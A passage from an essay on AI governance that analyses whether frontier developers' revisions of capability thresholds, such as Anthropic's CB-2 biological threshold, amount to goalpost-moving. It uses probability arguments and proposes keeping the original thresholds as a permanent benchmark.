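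A company that knows outsiders are counting its revisions can also make an occasional harmless concession. If self-serving companies make unfavourable revisions 30% of the time instead of 10%, two favourable revisions and one unfavourable one put the probability that the company is self-serving at 54%, so the reader has learned almost nothing. A revision should count as unfavourable only if it places a real burden on the company, as the Opus 4 safeguards did.

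### Lines drawn in ignorance, and the sum of small steps

Developers can reply that the first thresholds were guesses. OpenAI called its own "speculative" in 2023, and nobody then had good trials of how much models help people. It would be strange if three years of testing changed none of the thresholds. A company that keeps a bad threshold may also put its effort into complying with a rule that no longer protects anyone.

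If developers deliberately set their first thresholds too low, to be safe, sincere revisions will mostly raise them. Suppose that sincere revisions favour the company 70% of the time. Three favourable changes in a row then put the probability that the company is moving the goalposts at 68% instead of 85%. And if critics treat every revision as a betrayal, companies will learn to write thresholds so vague that they never need revising, which is the fault Popper criticised in theories that could not be refuted.

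Developers can also say in advance what they expect to change. Gupta and colleagues wrote that their scoring rules, marks and scenarios would probably need recalibration as models improve, but they expected their method's three-part structure to last. They retested the model with the same criteria after Amazon added safeguards, so the before-and-after comparison did not depend on new marks.

The best counterargument is that a series of defensible changes can still produce a much weaker standard. CB-2 is the clearest example. In March 2025, a model could reach the threshold that preceded CB-2 just by substantially speeding up a state weapons programme, and Anthropic expected such a model to require ASL-4 safeguards. By June 2026, speeding up an expert team was not enough to reach CB-2, and a model that did reach it would have needed only protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

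Some of the steps in between made the threshold easier to reach, and Anthropic had an argument for most of the others. But each argument compared the new text only with the version just before it, so nobody had to justify the total change. Even if a fair-minded reviewer is 90% sure that each of five loosening steps is right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%, assuming the doubts are independent.

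The same thing can happen across companies. GovAI worries that other developers will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Each could truthfully say it had stayed close to industry norms while those norms steadily weakened.

Developers could answer both sides by keeping the first version of each threshold as a permanent point of comparison. They could still act on the newest version, but for every major model they would also publish an assessment under the first. This would take little extra work because the assessors would already have most of the evidence. If the first version was too vague to apply, the developer could explain which words were unclear, which would support the claim that the threshold needed revising. If the first version gave a clear answer and the newest reversed it, the developer would have to defend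 the whole change, not only the latest revision.
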